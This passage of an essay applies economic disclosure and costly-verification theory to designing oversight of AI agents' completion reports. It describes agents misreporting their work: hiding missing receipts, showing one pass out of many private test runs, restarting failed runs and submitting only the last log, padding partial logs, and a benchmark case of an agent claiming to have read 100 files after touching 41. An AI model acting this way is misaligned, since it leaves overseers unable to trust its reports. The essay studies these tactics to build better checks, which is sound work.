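Many overseers break the last condition because they only accept or reject. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2022) shows what can happen when the receiver has only a few possible responses. In one example, quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and a buyer takes a product bundle only if its expected quality is at least 3/4.

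In the file-review version, the overseer accepts a report if it expects that the agent read at least 75 files. Suppose every agent that read 50 or more shows exactly 50 receipts. Those agents read 75 files on average, so the overseer accepts all of them. An agent that read 90 gains nothing by showing its other 40 receipts, and an agent that read 40 doesn't have 50 to show. The pattern is therefore stable, even though half of the accepted agents read fewer than 75 files.

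Full disclosure is also an equilibrium in this game, and the one the overseer would prefer, but the theory doesn't guarantee it. Giving one unit of credit per file would restore the incentive to show every receipt. An overseer that must accept or reject the whole review could announce that it will count 50 receipts as only 50 files. But it would then have to reject reviews it believes are good enough on average, so it needs the power to commit, which the second view relies on.

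### When showing proof is costly

Grossman warned that his theorem would not hold if disclosure were costly. Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, and Verrecchia (1983) modeled that case. Smith's Stanford lecture, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, gives a simple version of their model in which a firm pays a fixed cost *c* whenever it discloses.

An agent now shows its proof only if doing so raises the estimate by more than *c*. At the cut-off *T*, the agent does equally well either way. Showing proof gives it *T* − *c*, and staying silent gives it the average of the silent group, which is *T*/2 in the 100-file example, so *T* = 2*c*. If showing the receipts hurts the agent as much as losing 10 files from the estimate, *c* is 0.1. Agents that read fewer than 20 files then stay silent, and the overseer correctly credits them with 10, their average. Unraveling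 begins as before but stops at 20 files, because an agent just below that would lose more by showing its receipts than it would gain.

The table shows the result for other costs. The last column is the overseer's average squared error as a percentage of what it would be if no agent showed any proof.

| Cost of showing proof | Who stays silent | Estimate after silence | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
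| 0 | Only agents that read nothing | 0 | 0% |
| 0.05 | Fewer than 10 files read | 0.05 | 0.1% |
| 0.10 | Fewer than 20 | 0.10 | 0.8% |
| 0.25 | Fewer than 50 | 0.25 | 12.5% |
| 0.40 | Fewer than 80 | 0.40 | 51.2% |
| 0.50 or more | Everyone | 0.50 | 100% |

A small cost does little harm to the overseer, because the agents that stay silent are the ones that did the least and the overseer's estimate for them is fairly accurate. But at a cost of 0.4, even an agent that read 79 files would withhold its receipts.

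The agents as a group would be better off disclosing nothing. The overseer's estimates average 1/2 whatever they disclose, so one agent's gain is a loss to the others, and the cost of disclosure leaves the group worse off. When *c* is 0.1, four out of five agents disclose, at an average cost of 0.08 per run. Jovanovic concluded that markets produce more disclosure than is good for society and that governments should, if anything, subsidise sales without it. He cautioned that this seems to depend on his assumption that sellers cannot misrepresent their goods. The conclusion is also less applicable to an overseer of agents, which can use what it learns to send back an incomplete review. If missed defects are expensive, removing over 99% of the error seems worth an average cost of 0.08 per run.

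Smith mentions a common criticism of the model, that a firm's disclosure cost doesn't depend on what it has to show. For an agent showing file receipts, it probably would. Suppose showing receipts takes away a tenth of the credit they earn, so that an agent with 60 receipts loses 0.06 and nets 0.54. If all agents below a cut-off *t* stayed silent, each would earn *t*/2, but an agent just below the cut-off could net about 0.9*t* by showing its receipts. No cut-off above zero can hold, so unraveling is complete. The same is true whenever showing receipts takes away less than half of the credit. An overseer should therefore avoid demands that take the same effort however much work the agent did, such as a long written justification, and prefer proof that accumulates item by item.

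If the work is too hard to prove, Grossman's alternative is to guarantee the outcome. A lawyer could document every past case, but it is simpler to charge $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss. A full warranty pays the buyer the whole difference between a good outcome and a bad one, so the buyer no longer needs to know the seller's quality. Any seller that offers less reveals that it expects to fail too often. Similarly, a coding agent's credit could depend on whether its fix still works a month later. During training, a developer can do this by delaying the score. In deployment, the agent has no money to forfeit, so the company that supplies it would have to provide the guarantee.

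### When the overseer can turn the proof against the agent

Unraveling starts when an agent gains by proving its exact position. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) studies cases in which nobody gains from this, because the receiver sets the terms after seeing the proof and can take all the benefit. Its main example reverses the roles in Grossman's market. The buyer can prove how much it values a product to a monopolist, who then sets the price. A buyer that proves a value of $80 will be charged $80 and gain nothing from the purchase.

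Ali and colleagues make three assumptions. First, the sender never does better by revealing its type completely than by leaving the receiver unsure. Second, every message has a worst-case type, one that no sender of that message would want to be taken for. Third, a slight change in the receiver's beliefs can break any tie between its best responses without much changing what it does. Under these assumptions, they prove that equilibria can come as close as one likes to any pair of average payoffs that some way of releasing information could produce. The possibilities include full disclosure, complete silence and a wide range of partial disclosure.

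A case with numbers shows how wide the range is. Let the buyer's value be equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and let the product cost the seller nothing:

- If buyers prove their exact values, the seller charges each one its full value. The seller earns 1/2 on average and buyers gain nothing.
- If buyers prove nothing, the seller does best to charge 1/2, and only the half of buyers with higher values accept. The seller earns 1/4 on average and buyers gain 1/8.
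- If buyers prove only which bracket they are in (1/2 to 1, 1/4 to 1/2, 1/8 to 1/4 and so on), the seller does best to charge the bottom of each bracket, and everyone buys. The seller earns 1/3 and buyers gain 1/6.

All three are equilibria because the seller can respond to any unexpected report by assuming the highest value it allows, so no buyer gains by departing from the pattern. The seller is still sceptical, but scepticism no longer forces buyers to reveal their exact values, because it can support vague reports as easily as exact ones. According to the theorem, other equilibria bring the buyers' average gain arbitrarily close to 1/4.

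This result doesn't apply to the file review itself. Ali and colleagues give almost the same game as an example where their theorem fails, with a type spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a receiver that only wants an accurate estimate. Full revelation is the only outcome in that game. An agent that read all 100 files gains from proving it, as long as the overseer doesn't use the proof to take the gain away.

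Some overseers might take an agent's proof of how few steps a job took and cut its next budget to exactly that number. The agent would then lose all its slack by giving exact proof, and would do better to report only that the job fitted within the budget. Current agents may not respond to this, because training often scores each run separately, ignoring the next run's budget. But the companies that sell agents still have an incentive to be vague, since a supplier that proves a job cost it one dollar can expect the customer to ask for a lower price. An overseer that wants full proof of completion should therefore avoid using it to set quotas, budgets or fees.

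### Whether people presume the worst

The theory also requires overseers to be as suspicious of silence as Grossman's buyers. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in the laboratory with a simple game. Senders chose whether to disclose private information, and receivers had to act on what they were told or not told. The researchers also asked both sides what they believed about each other, to distinguish receivers who misjudged what silence meant from those who understood it but did not act accordingly.

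Unraveling stopped partway, with senders disclosing favourable information and withholding unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders withheld. Their stated beliefs showed the same error as their actions, so they had misjudged what silence meant. Senders predicted receivers' actions accurately on average, and they withheld more when they expected more leniency. An agent trained on human approval could learn to withhold in the same way without holding any beliefs about its users, because reports that don't mention gaps in the work score better.

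A small calculation suggests that the rule still works in the file review when a few overseers trust silent agents too much, but not when many do. Suppose half of all overseers are trusting and assume that a silent agent read 50 files, the average for all agents. The other half are sceptical and correctly infer the average for silent agents. If agents can't tell the two groups apart, then in equilibrium those that read fewer than 33 files stay silent, and they read about 17 on average. If only one overseer in ten is trusting, the cut-off falls to nine files.

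Jin and colleagues found this excess trust "in the absence of repeated feedback", so receivers might learn to be more skeptical if they kept finding out what senders had withheld. Users of AI agents have little chance to learn this, because they rarely find out which files an agent skipped.

A good reputation can encourage an agent to disclose less. Chen and Jin (2026), in *When Public Signals Backfire*, added to the disclosure game a public signal that was correlated to varying degrees with what the sender knew. In their experiment, the more favourable the signal, the less senders disclosed, and receivers who got no disclosure moved their guesses towards the signal. Receivers could end up knowing less than they would have without the signal. The loss was greatest at moderate correlations, where the signal was informative enough to sway receivers but too noisy to replace the missing disclosure.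 For most jobs, a model's benchmark scores are probably a moderately correlated signal. If an overseer relaxes because the agent comes from a highly rated model, the agent has more to gain by leaving things out.

The simplest way to avoid human leniency is to have a program count the receipts and give credit only for those. This works for the 100 files, where the overseer can specify the full proof in advance. It is harder to justify when an honest agent might lack a receipt through no fault of its own, because the program would treat that agent the same as one that had skipped the file.

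## Second view: fix in advance which proof counts

An overseer can safely presume the worst only if it knows what complete proof looks like and that the agent has it. An agent can make it harder to tell what complete proof looks like by collecting a lot of evidence and showing only the favorable part. It can also make it harder to tell whether it has the proof by claiming that the proof was lost through no fault of its own. Under the second view, the overseer decides before the work starts which proof will count, how the agent must collect it, and what each possible result will earn.

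### When an honest agent may have no proof

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) asks why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. Disclosure seems to cost nothing here, so by Grossman's argument managers should disclose everything. One explanation, which Jung and Kwon developed in 1988, is that investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news. Managers can prove what a forecast says, but they can't prove that they don't have one.

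In the review of 100 files, suppose the system that issues receipts fails in a share *q* of runs. In those runs the agent has no receipts to show, however many files it read. In all other runs it has its receipts but may withhold them. When a report arrives without receipts, the overseer can't tell whether the system failed or the agent withheld them.

Suppose agents with receipts show them only if they read more than a share *t* of the files. Reports without receipts then come from a share *q* of agents that had none, which read 1/2 of the files on average, and a share (1 − *q*)*t* that are hiding theirs, which read *t*/2 on average. The overseer's estimate for a report without receipts is the weighted average of the two:

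[*q* · 1/2 + (1 − *q*)*t* · *t*/2] / [*q* + (1 − *q*)*t*]

An agent at the cut-off does equally well either way, so this estimate must equal *t*. Multiplying out gives (1 − *q*)*t*² + 2*qt* − *q* = 0, and the positive solution is *t* = √*q* / (1 + √*q*). When values are not evenly spread, the condition in Jiang's lectures is *q*(*µ* − *t*) = (1 − *q*)∫*F*(*s*)d*s*, where *µ* is the average value, *F*(*s*) is the share of agents at or below *s*, and the integral runs from the lowest value to *t*.

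| Chance that the receipts are missing | Agents with receipts hide them if they read fewer than | Reports that arrive without receipts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 files | 71% |
| 10% | 24 files | 32% |
| 1% | 9 files | 10% |
| 0.01% | 1 file | 1% |

The last column is √*q*, which in this example is also the share of silent agents that really had no receipts. If the system breaks down in 1% of runs, 10% of reports arrive without receipts, and nine out of ten of those come from agents hiding them. Cutting the breakdown rate a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%, lowers the cut-off only about ninefold.

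This disadvantages the agents with genuine breakdowns. When *q* is 10%, they read 50 files on average and get credit for 24, while the agents that hide their receipts read 12 on average and also get credit for 24. The overseer can't help the first group by being more suspicious, and it has no grounds to be, since Smith notes that the equilibrium estimate for silence is already the lowest that any pattern of disclosure could justify.

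Smith also points out that the silent group may include managers who don't care about the share price. Similarly, an agent might have receipts but not attach them because nothing in its training depended on them. So *q* covers more than technical faults, and silence could still be ambiguous even if the overseer's logging were perfect.

*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* (Hummel, Morgan and Stocken, 2017) proves that full disclosure is never an equilibrium once the receiver doubts whether the sender is informed. As the sender, a manager who only wants a high share price hides the worst news, while one whose interests roughly match the investors' discloses the worst news and hides the moderately bad news. If agents behave like the second kind of manager, they would report that they had deleted a database but not that they had skipped forty files, so an overseer should not take an admission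 of the deletion as a sign that the rest of the report is complete.

The overseer can lower *q* by naming a form of proof that it knows the agent can produce. It can also tell the agent to confirm after the first few files that receipts are arriving, and to stop if they aren't. At that point the agent has done little work and has little to hide, so a report of a breakdown is more believable than it would be at the end.

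### The best of ten runs

An agent with plenty of proof can mislead by choosing which pieces to show. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only *k* of a salesman's *N* pieces of data, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the *k* most favourable. This doesn't fool the buyer, who assumes that every unreported piece is no better than the worst one reported. But the buyer has to know *N* for this. Milgrom suggested studying the case where *N* is random and can't be verified, but did not pursue it.

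For an agent, *N* is often the number of times it ran a check. Some software tests pass or fail partly by chance, and a language model asked to grade the same work twice may give two different scores. Suppose a check passes 90% of the time if the agent did the work and 20% of the time if it didn't, with each run independent of the others. Before seeing any result, the overseer thinks the agent is as likely to have done the work as not.

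If overseer and agent agree on a single run and it passes, the chance that the agent did the work rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or 82%. If the agent can instead run the check up to ten times in private and show one pass, an agent that did the work is practically certain to get one, but an agent that didn't will still get one with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. That pass raises the overseer's estimate only to 1 / (1 + 0.89), or 53%. With a limit of two private runs the estimate would be 73%, and with five it would be 60%.

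An overseer that doesn't know about the hidden runs will still put the chance that the job was done at 82%, and will accept 89% rather than 20% of the jobs the agent never did. If it knows that agents may hide runs, it will discount every pass, including one from an agent that ran the check only once.

The ten runs together contain far more information than the one the agent shows. If the overseer saw all ten results and accepted the work when at least six were passes, it would reject completed work about 0.2% of the time and accept missing work about 0.6% of the time. It could also do fairly well without seeing the failures if it asked for five passes out of at most ten runs, which would raise its estimate to 97%. But this depends on the limit of ten, since an agent that did no work could collect five passes in an average of 25 runs.

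Hedge funds do something similar with their trading records. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Shaofei Jiang, 2019) gives the example of a new fund that trades its own money for a while before taking outside investors, who never learn when this trial period began. The manager can therefore drop a bad first few weeks and present the rest as the whole record. However long that record is, investors always have some reason to suspect that a worse stretch came before it. In the model's equilibrium, managers leave in some early losses they could have cut, and investors disregard those losses. An agent that restarts a failed run and submits only the log of the last attempt hides its failures in the same way.

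### What to settle before the work starts

The example suggests fixing the test and the number of runs in advance, and requiring the agent to report every result. Scepticism then works again because the overseer knows *N*. If agent and overseer agree on ten runs and the agent shows seven passes, the overseer can count the missing three as failures, so the agent gains nothing by hiding them.

The agreement has to be specific enough that the agent can't choose among versions of the test. One agent in the study by Yang and colleagues reported a successful health check that it had run on the previous version of the software. The instruction "run a health check" would have allowed this, so the agreement needs to say "run this check on the version you have just deployed." The overseer also needs to know when the first run began, or the agent can discard a bad series and start another. A counter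 outside the agent's control would be enough, and the fourth view explains how to build one.

The overseer can still let the agent run as many extra checks as it likes while it works, and base credit only on the agreed runs at the end. A programmer who never ran a test before the final one would write worse software. If the agent finds a better check halfway through, it can report the result separately and note that it chose this check itself.

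An agent that knows the test in advance can work towards passing it and neglect everything else. The overseer can reduce this risk by fixing the test without revealing it, or by announcing that it will pick files at random for close inspection after the agent reports. The overseer also may not know the right test yet. In a search for security flaws, for example, it can specify which files the agent must read, but not which flaws count as success.

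### Whether the overseer must bind itself

An overseer could announce its rule in advance without committing to it. *Evidence Games: Truth and Commitment* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2017) shows that in a large class of cases, being able to commit gives no advantage.

The main example is a professor negotiating a salary with a dean. The dean wants to pay what the professor is worth, and the professor wants as much as possible. Half of professors have no evidence of their value and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good evidence, such as an accepted paper, and are worth 90. The other quarter have bad evidence, such as a rejection, and are worth 30. If the dean has not committed to a pay rule in advance, professors with good evidence show it and get 90. Those with bad evidence hide it, so the dean can't tell them from those with no evidence and pays both groups their average worth of 50,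 which is (50% × 60 + 25% × 30) / 75%.

The dean does no better by announcing a salary schedule and sticking to it. Professors will reveal a rejection only if the dean pays them at least as much for it as for silence. But professors with rejections are worth less than those with no evidence, so paying them more would move both salaries further from what the dean thinks is right. The dean therefore does best by paying both groups the same, and the best single salary is again 50.

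The general theorem rests on this argument. Hard evidence can't be faked, so an agent can only reveal all its evidence (the "whole truth") or reveal part of it and look like an agent that has less (a "partial truth"). If one type of agent gains by passing for another, the type it imitates must be worth more. The overseer could separate them only by giving the less valuable type the higher reward, which is never optimal. The theorem assumes that all agents want a higher reward, whatever their evidence, and that the overseer has a single ideal reward for any mix of types and does worse the further the reward is from that ideal.

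The theorem also assumes truth-leaning, which means that an agent reveals everything if it would earn the same either way, and that any agent has a tiny chance of revealing everything regardless. This rules out equilibria based on excessive suspicion. Suppose some professors have both an acceptance and a rejection and are worth only 42. A dean could assume that anyone who shows an acceptance is hiding a rejection, and pay 42 for it. If the dean pays 60 for silence, nobody will show an acceptance, so nothing will correct the dean's assumption. If a few professors always show everything, the dean has to take an unexpected acceptance at face value. An overseer that treats every passing test as probably cherry-picked could get stuck in the same way.

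The file review gives the same answer as the professor example. If the overseer commits to giving credit *x* for any report without receipts, agents with receipts hide them when they have read less than *x*. The average squared gap between credit and truth is then *q*[1/12 + (1/2 − *x*)²] + (1 − *q*)*x*³/3. Minimising this gives the same equation as for the cut-off *t*, so the best credit to commit to is the one the overseer would have given without committing. When *q* is 10%, a report without receipts gets credit for 24 files, and the typical (root-mean-square) error is 14 files. Giving no credit without receipts would raise the error to 18 files, and giving credit for 50 files would raise it to 21.

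But this counts only errors in the credit. Most overseers also want to know which files the agent skipped, so that someone can read them, and the strict program is better for that. When agents get no credit without receipts, every agent that has receipts shows them, and the overseer learns the exact truth about 90% of runs. It can privately assume that the other 10% read 50 files each, which brings the typical error in its beliefs down to 9 files. It then has to give those agents zero credit while believing that they did half the work, which takes commitment. A scoring program used in training can easily keep to such a rule. If breakdowns happen at random, the rule lowers every agent's expected credit in the same proportion, so it shouldn't teach agents anything harmful. If breakdowns are more common on hard tasks, it would teach agents to avoid those tasks.

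Hart and colleagues apply their theorem to the right to remain silent. They argue that courts should be free to draw conclusions from a defendant's silence, because the dean's inference from silence is also part of the best possible schedule. By the same reasoning, an overseer should not promise to ignore missing logs.

### Agents that dislike hiding things

Commitment can help if agents with different evidence want different things. In a counterexample by Hart and colleagues, half of professors have no evidence and are worth 60, and half have bad evidence and are worth 30. The professors with bad evidence now want a salary as close as possible to 50, perhaps because a higher one would bring duties they dislike. Without commitment, nobody shows any evidence and the dean pays everyone 45. With commitment, the dean can offer 30 for bad evidence and 75 for silence. Professors with bad evidence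 then show it, because 30 is closer to 50 than 75 is, and only the professors without evidence are overpaid. The best schedule pays 70 for silence. But once a professor has kept silent, the dean knows that 60 would be the right salary, so the scheme works only if the dean can't go back on it.

Osun and Ozbay tested the theory in a laboratory with a simple evidence game and found that commitment did make a difference. It raised the rewards of the people who held the evidence and made the other side's assessments more accurate. Osun and Ozbay attribute this to lying aversion. Some people share evidence that counts against them even when it lowers their reward, and someone who sets the rewards in advance can take advantage of that.

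Suppose the original professors would give up as much as 10 in salary to avoid concealing a rejection. If the dean can't commit to salaries in advance, the dean pays 30 for a rejection and at least 50 for silence. The gap is more than 10, so professors conceal their rejections. If the dean can commit, offering about 43 for a rejection and 53 for silence is just enough to get professors to reveal them. The dean's average squared error then falls from 150 to 67. But this overpays for rejections, so the dean would be tempted to cut the salary to 30 as soon as a professor revealed one.

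This carries over to AI agents only if they have anything like lying aversion. In about a fifth of the incomplete runs in OverclaimBench, agents admitted that the work was incomplete, although nothing suggests that they expected a reward. If training has produced even a weak aversion to lying, an overseer should promise a larger reward for admitting incomplete work than the work deserves, and keep that promise.

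### When the overseer can read only part of the proof

An overseer without time to read everything has to limit the proof it accepts. In two papers from 2004 and 2006 that Hart and colleagues build on, Glazer and Rubinstein studied a listener who can only accept or reject, and a speaker who always wants acceptance. They allowed any restrictions on what each speaker can show. They found that the best rule the listener could commit to is also an equilibrium without commitment, so a listener who announces the rule has no reason to break it. There can also be other, worse equilibria.

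Suppose an agent has built five components, each equally likely to work or not, and the overseer wants to accept the job if at least three work. Each working component produces a test log that the agent can't forge, but the overseer has time to read only two logs, and the agent picks which. If the overseer accepts any two logs as proof, it will wrongly accept every job with exactly two working components. This happens in 10 of the 32 possible combinations.

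Now suppose the overseer announces beforehand that components 1, 2 and 3 form one group and components 4 and 5 another, and that both logs must come from the same group. Any job with three working components has two in the same group, so the overseer still accepts every good job. Of the ten combinations with exactly two working components, it accepts only four. Its error rate falls from 31% to 12.5%, though it still reads only two logs.

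The overseer doesn't need to bind itself to this rule. Under the rule, a job backed by two logs from the same group has an 80% chance of being good. An agent shows two logs from different groups only when it has nothing better, so the overseer will want to reject the job. But accepting any two logs is also an equilibrium, because 62% of the jobs accepted that way are good. Announcing the rule is useful because the agent and overseer then know which of the two equilibria to follow.

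The five components also illustrate a condition called normality, which Shaofei Jiang takes from work by Bull and Watson and by Lipman and Seppi. Evidence is normal if each agent has one message that proves everything its available messages could prove together. An agent that can hand over all its evidence satisfies this, because the full set is such a message. An agent that has two logs but may show only one does not, because it needs log A to prove that it isn't an agent with only log B, and log B to prove that it isn't an agent with only log A. The overseer can ask for everything when normality holds, but when limits on reading time break it, what the overseer can learn depends on what it asks for.

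Green and Laffont (1986) give a related condition for when an overseer can restrict itself to rules that make honesty the agent's best choice. This is safe whatever the agents' preferences only if every agent can reveal its own position truthfully and imitation carries over, meaning that if agent A can pass for B and B can pass for C, then A can pass for C. Hard evidence satisfies both requirements as long as the agent can show all of it.

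When evidence is partly forgeable, the overseer may do better by letting some agents exaggerate. Suppose an idle agent can fake a partial log but not a full one, and an agent that did part of the work can pad its log into a full one. Hart and colleagues give an example with this structure, in which the agents' work is worth 0, 1 or 3, with equal probability. If the overseer wants honest reports from everyone, it can't pay more for a partial log than for an admission of idleness, or more for a full log than for a partial one. The best it can do then is pay everyone the average, 4/3, which gives an average squared error of 1.56. If it instead pays nothing for a partial log and 2 for a full one, the middle agent pads its log and is overpaid, but the idle agent gets nothing, and the error falls to 0.67.

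So the rule that assigns credit most accurately may encourage some agents to lie. A developer would probably still not want to train agents under it, because the habit of padding logs could spread to other tasks. It would be safer to find a kind of proof that agents can't pad.

When an overseer runs several agents on the same job, one agent's credit may depend on what the others prove. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019) showed in *Mechanisms with Evidence* that, in a class of problems with any number of agents, commitment is still unnecessary and the overseer gains nothing by randomising. Their proof reduces the problem to a separate, simple disclosure game with each agent. In these problems the agents supply the evidence. Commitment and randomness both become useful when overseers spend resources on their own checks, which the third view covers.

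### How selective proof changes the work

So far we have assumed that the agent finishes its work before deciding what to show. In *Disclosure and Choice* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014), the agent also chooses which work to do, and the freedom to hide bad results leads it to take bad risks.

In their example, an agent picks one of two projects. One is worth 4 for certain, and the other is equally likely to be worth 6 or nothing. The overseer can't see which project the agent picked, and the agent cares only about the overseer's estimate of the result. With probability *p*, the agent gets proof of the result, which it may show or hide. A coding agent might have to choose this way between a dependable repair and an ambitious rewrite.

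The repair is worth more on average, but the overseer can't count on the agent choosing it. If the overseer assumed the agent had chosen the repair, it would credit any report without proof with 4. An agent that secretly tried the rewrite could then show a success and get 6, or hide a failure and still get 4. It would average 4 + *p*, which is more than it would get for the repair. When *p* is 1/2 or less, the only equilibrium is that the agent always attempts the rewrite. The overseer expects this and gives less credit to reports without proof, so the agent averages 3, which is less than it would get if it couldn't choose what to show.

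Ben-Porath and colleagues proved that the agent always gets at least half the credit that the best project would have earned it, and that the loss can come arbitrarily close to half. The worst cases combine a project that very rarely succeeds but is extremely valuable when it does with an agent that seldom has proof. If proof is missing with probability *q*, the agent is guaranteed a share of 1/(1 + *q*). It loses at most about 9% if proof is missing in 10% of runs, and at most a third if proof is missing in half of them. Useful work falls by the same share, because the agent's average credit equals the average value of what it produces.

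Making part of the agent's payoff depend on the true result, once it comes out, limits the damage further. If that part is a fraction *α* of the payoff, the guaranteed share is at least (1 + √*α*)/2, which is 75% when *α* is a quarter and 60% when it is 4%. The distortion disappears if the agent has no influence over which results the overseer sees. An agreement to report every result, good or bad, would remove that influence, so it improves the choice of work as well as the report.

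An overseer might instead add a second agent that looks for failures and reports them. Ben-Porath and colleagues included such a challenger, which benefits when the overseer's estimate is low and may also obtain proof. If only the challenger can obtain proof, the agent becomes too cautious, because the challenger may expose its failures but won't report even a spectacular success. The losses can then be larger than without a challenger. If the agent cares only about the overseer's estimate, the project it chooses may yield an arbitrarily small fraction of what the best one would have. The agent chooses the best project only when it and the challenger are equally likely to have proof. A coding agent paired with a reviewer that reports only faults would therefore need roughly the same access to the test results as the reviewer. Otherwise, it would learn to prefer small, safe changes.

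## Third view: check some reports and penalise the false ones

An overseer can also accept most completion reports as they stand, inspect a few closely itself, and penalise the agent for any that turn out to be false. The agent doesn't need to supply receipts, and the overseer makes only a fraction of the checks that full verification would require. Economists call this costly state verification, because the overseer can learn the truth about any report but each check takes resources.

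### Which reports to check

The idea comes from finance. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, wanted to explain why a bond pays the same amount whether the firm has a very good year or an adequate one. In his model, a firm knows its own income and an investor doesn't, but an audit can reveal it at a cost. The two agree in advance when an audit will take place and what the firm will pay in each case.

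Because the firm decides what to report, it must owe the same amount, *C*, whenever there is no audit. Otherwise it would report whichever income carried the lowest payment. When there is an audit, the payment plus the cost of the audit must come to less than *C*, or the firm would never ask for one. Townsend shows that, under some further assumptions about costs and attitudes to risk, the best agreement audits only incomes below a cut-off. A firm that can pay *C* does so without an audit, while a firm that can't pay declares bankruptcy and is audited.

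Gale and Hellwig (1985), in *Incentive-Compatible Debt Contracts*, likewise found that ordinary debt is the best contract in a simple model of lending. They also found that, whenever costly bankruptcy is possible, firms invest less than they would if everyone could see their income. An overseer would presumably also delegate less to AI agents if checking their reports took a lot of work.

Lenders check low reports because borrowers gain by understating their income, but an overseer should check high ones because agents gain by overstating their work. If the overseer copied Townsend's contract, it would give every unchecked report the same modest credit, and an agent that wanted more would have to submit to a check. This requires little checking by lenders, because few firms go bankrupt, but a lot by an overseer whose agents usually succeed, because it has to check every success.

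Checking reports at random takes less work. Townsend gave an example in which random audits do better than his own fixed rule, and he considered this a major criticism of that rule. The threat of an audit keeps people honest even when most reports are not audited. *Samurai Accountant* (Border and Sobel, 1987) works out efficient schemes for collecting money from a person whose wealth is unknown to the collector. In these schemes, the chance of an audit falls as wealth rises, and the person gets a rebate after an audit. For agents the direction reverses again, so the chance of a check should rise with the size of the claim.

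### How often to check

Suppose an agent has failed at its task. If it admits this, it gets *h*. If it claims success, the overseer checks the claim with probability *p* (the audit probability), and a check exposes a false claim with probability *d* (the detection rate). An exposed agent loses the reward *g* and pays a penalty *L*. A false claim therefore earns (1 − *pd*)*g* − *pdL* on average. Lying doesn't pay if this is no more than *h*, which rearranges to

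*pd* ≥ (*g* − *h*) / (*g* + *L*)

The left side is the chance that the overseer catches a given lie, and the right side is the agent's gain from the lie divided by its loss if caught.

Suppose the reward for a success claim is *g* = 1, the reward for admitting failure is *h* = 0, the penalty for a caught lie is *L* = 4, and checks expose half of the false claims they examine. The overseer must then check 40% of success claims to catch one lie in five, the minimum needed to remove the gain from lying. If admitting failure earns 0.3 instead of nothing, checking 28% is enough. *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (2019) gives the same condition for perfect checks and no penalty beyond losing the reward, where *p*, the share of claims checked, must be at least 1 − *h*/*g*.

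| Penalty *L* (with *g* = 1) | Checks needed if *d* = 1, *h* = 0 | If *d* = 0.5, *h* = 0 | If *d* = 0.5, *h* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | Even 100% is too few | Even 100% is too few |
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 70% |
| 4 | 20% | 40% | 28% |
| 9 | 10% | 20% | 14% |
| 19 | 5% | 10% | 7% |

Raising *h* reduces the checking needed but weakens the agent's reason to work. Suppose an agent that puts in effort *c* succeeds with probability *π* and otherwise admits failure. Its average reward minus effort is *πg* + (1 − *π*)*h* − *c*, whereas an agent that does nothing and admits failure gets *h*. The agent therefore works only if *π*(*g* − *h*) ≥ *c*.

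If *π* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.4, the gap between *g* and *h* has to be at least 0.5. The overseer can then raise *h* to 0.5 and cut its checks from 40% to 20%, but no further. If the task is harder and *π* is only 0.5, *h* can't exceed 0.2, and the overseer has to check 32%. So it can afford to pay least for admissions on hard tasks, where it would hear the most of them. (The fifth view covers attempts to train agents by rewarding admissions.)

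Border and Sobel's rebates suggest another way to reduce checking. The overseer pays less for an unchecked claim but adds a bonus *B* when a claim passes a check, so that an honest success still earns 1 on average. An agent caught making a false claim now loses the bonus as well, which is equivalent to raising the penalty by (1 − *p*)*B*. With *B* = 2, the overseer in the example can check 31% of claims instead of 40%, even allowing for false claims that pass a check and collect the bonus. This is most useful when the overseer can't impose much of a penalty.

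If the penalty can be made severe enough, the formula seems to allow almost no checking. With *L* = 999, checking one claim in 500 would be enough. Townsend noted that with severe enough punishment, the audit probability can be arbitrarily close to zero, but not zero, because then nothing would deter lying. Experiments can help answer whether severe penalties can replace frequent checks, and the first results are discouraging.

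### Spot checks on part of a report

The overseer need not check a whole report. If it picks *m* of the 100 files at random and can tell whether the agent read each one, an agent that read a share *s* escapes with probability *s*^*m*. The overseer therefore exposes a claim to have read everything with probability 1 − *s*^*m*. Ten files expose an agent that read 90 of the 100 with probability 0.65. (The formula treats the draws as independent. With ten different files, the figure is 0.67.)

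Spot checks easily catch gross exaggeration. In the OverclaimBench security audit, Claude Fable 5 touched 41 of the 100 files and claimed to have read them all. Checking three random files would have exposed this about 93% of the time. An agent that skipped a single file is much harder to catch, and how much this matters depends on how the overseer gives credit.

Under an all-or-nothing rule, an agent that read 99 of 100 files gets 0 if it admits this and 1 if it lies successfully. With *L* = 4, the overseer has to catch that lie one time in five, so it must inspect 20 files in every report that claims a complete review.

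Now suppose the agent lists the files it read, earns 0.01 for each, and forfeits everything if the overseer picks one that it didn't read. An agent that read 60 files but lists all 100 passes a single random check with probability 0.6, so it earns 0.6 on average, the same as if it had told the truth. The same holds for any other numbers, so checking one file per report removes any expected gain from exaggerating, and any added penalty makes exaggerating a loss. With a penalty of *L* = 4, the overseer can remove the incentive by checking one file in only one of every five reports, or about 200 of the 100,000 files covered by 1,000 reports.

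Spreading a fixed number of checks across more reports also catches more false ones. If agents have read 90 files each and claim 100, checking one file from each of ten reports exposes one false report on average, while checking ten files from one report exposes 0.65. This ignores the effort of opening each report, which could make it better to check more files in fewer reports if someone has to learn the background of each job.

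The calculation assumes that the overseer can check a file and tell whether the agent read it. A receipt would show this. Without receipts, the overseer might plant defects in some files and see whether the agent reports them. But in experiments by Smyth and colleagues, agents missed about one in six planted defects even when they had seen all the relevant lines, so penalising every miss would punish many agents that had done the reading. The overseer could also ask questions about a file's contents, but this works only if the agent can no longer open the file.

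### Choosing which part to check

Choosing checks at random isn't always best. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies a listener who can check only one aspect of the speaker's case before deciding.

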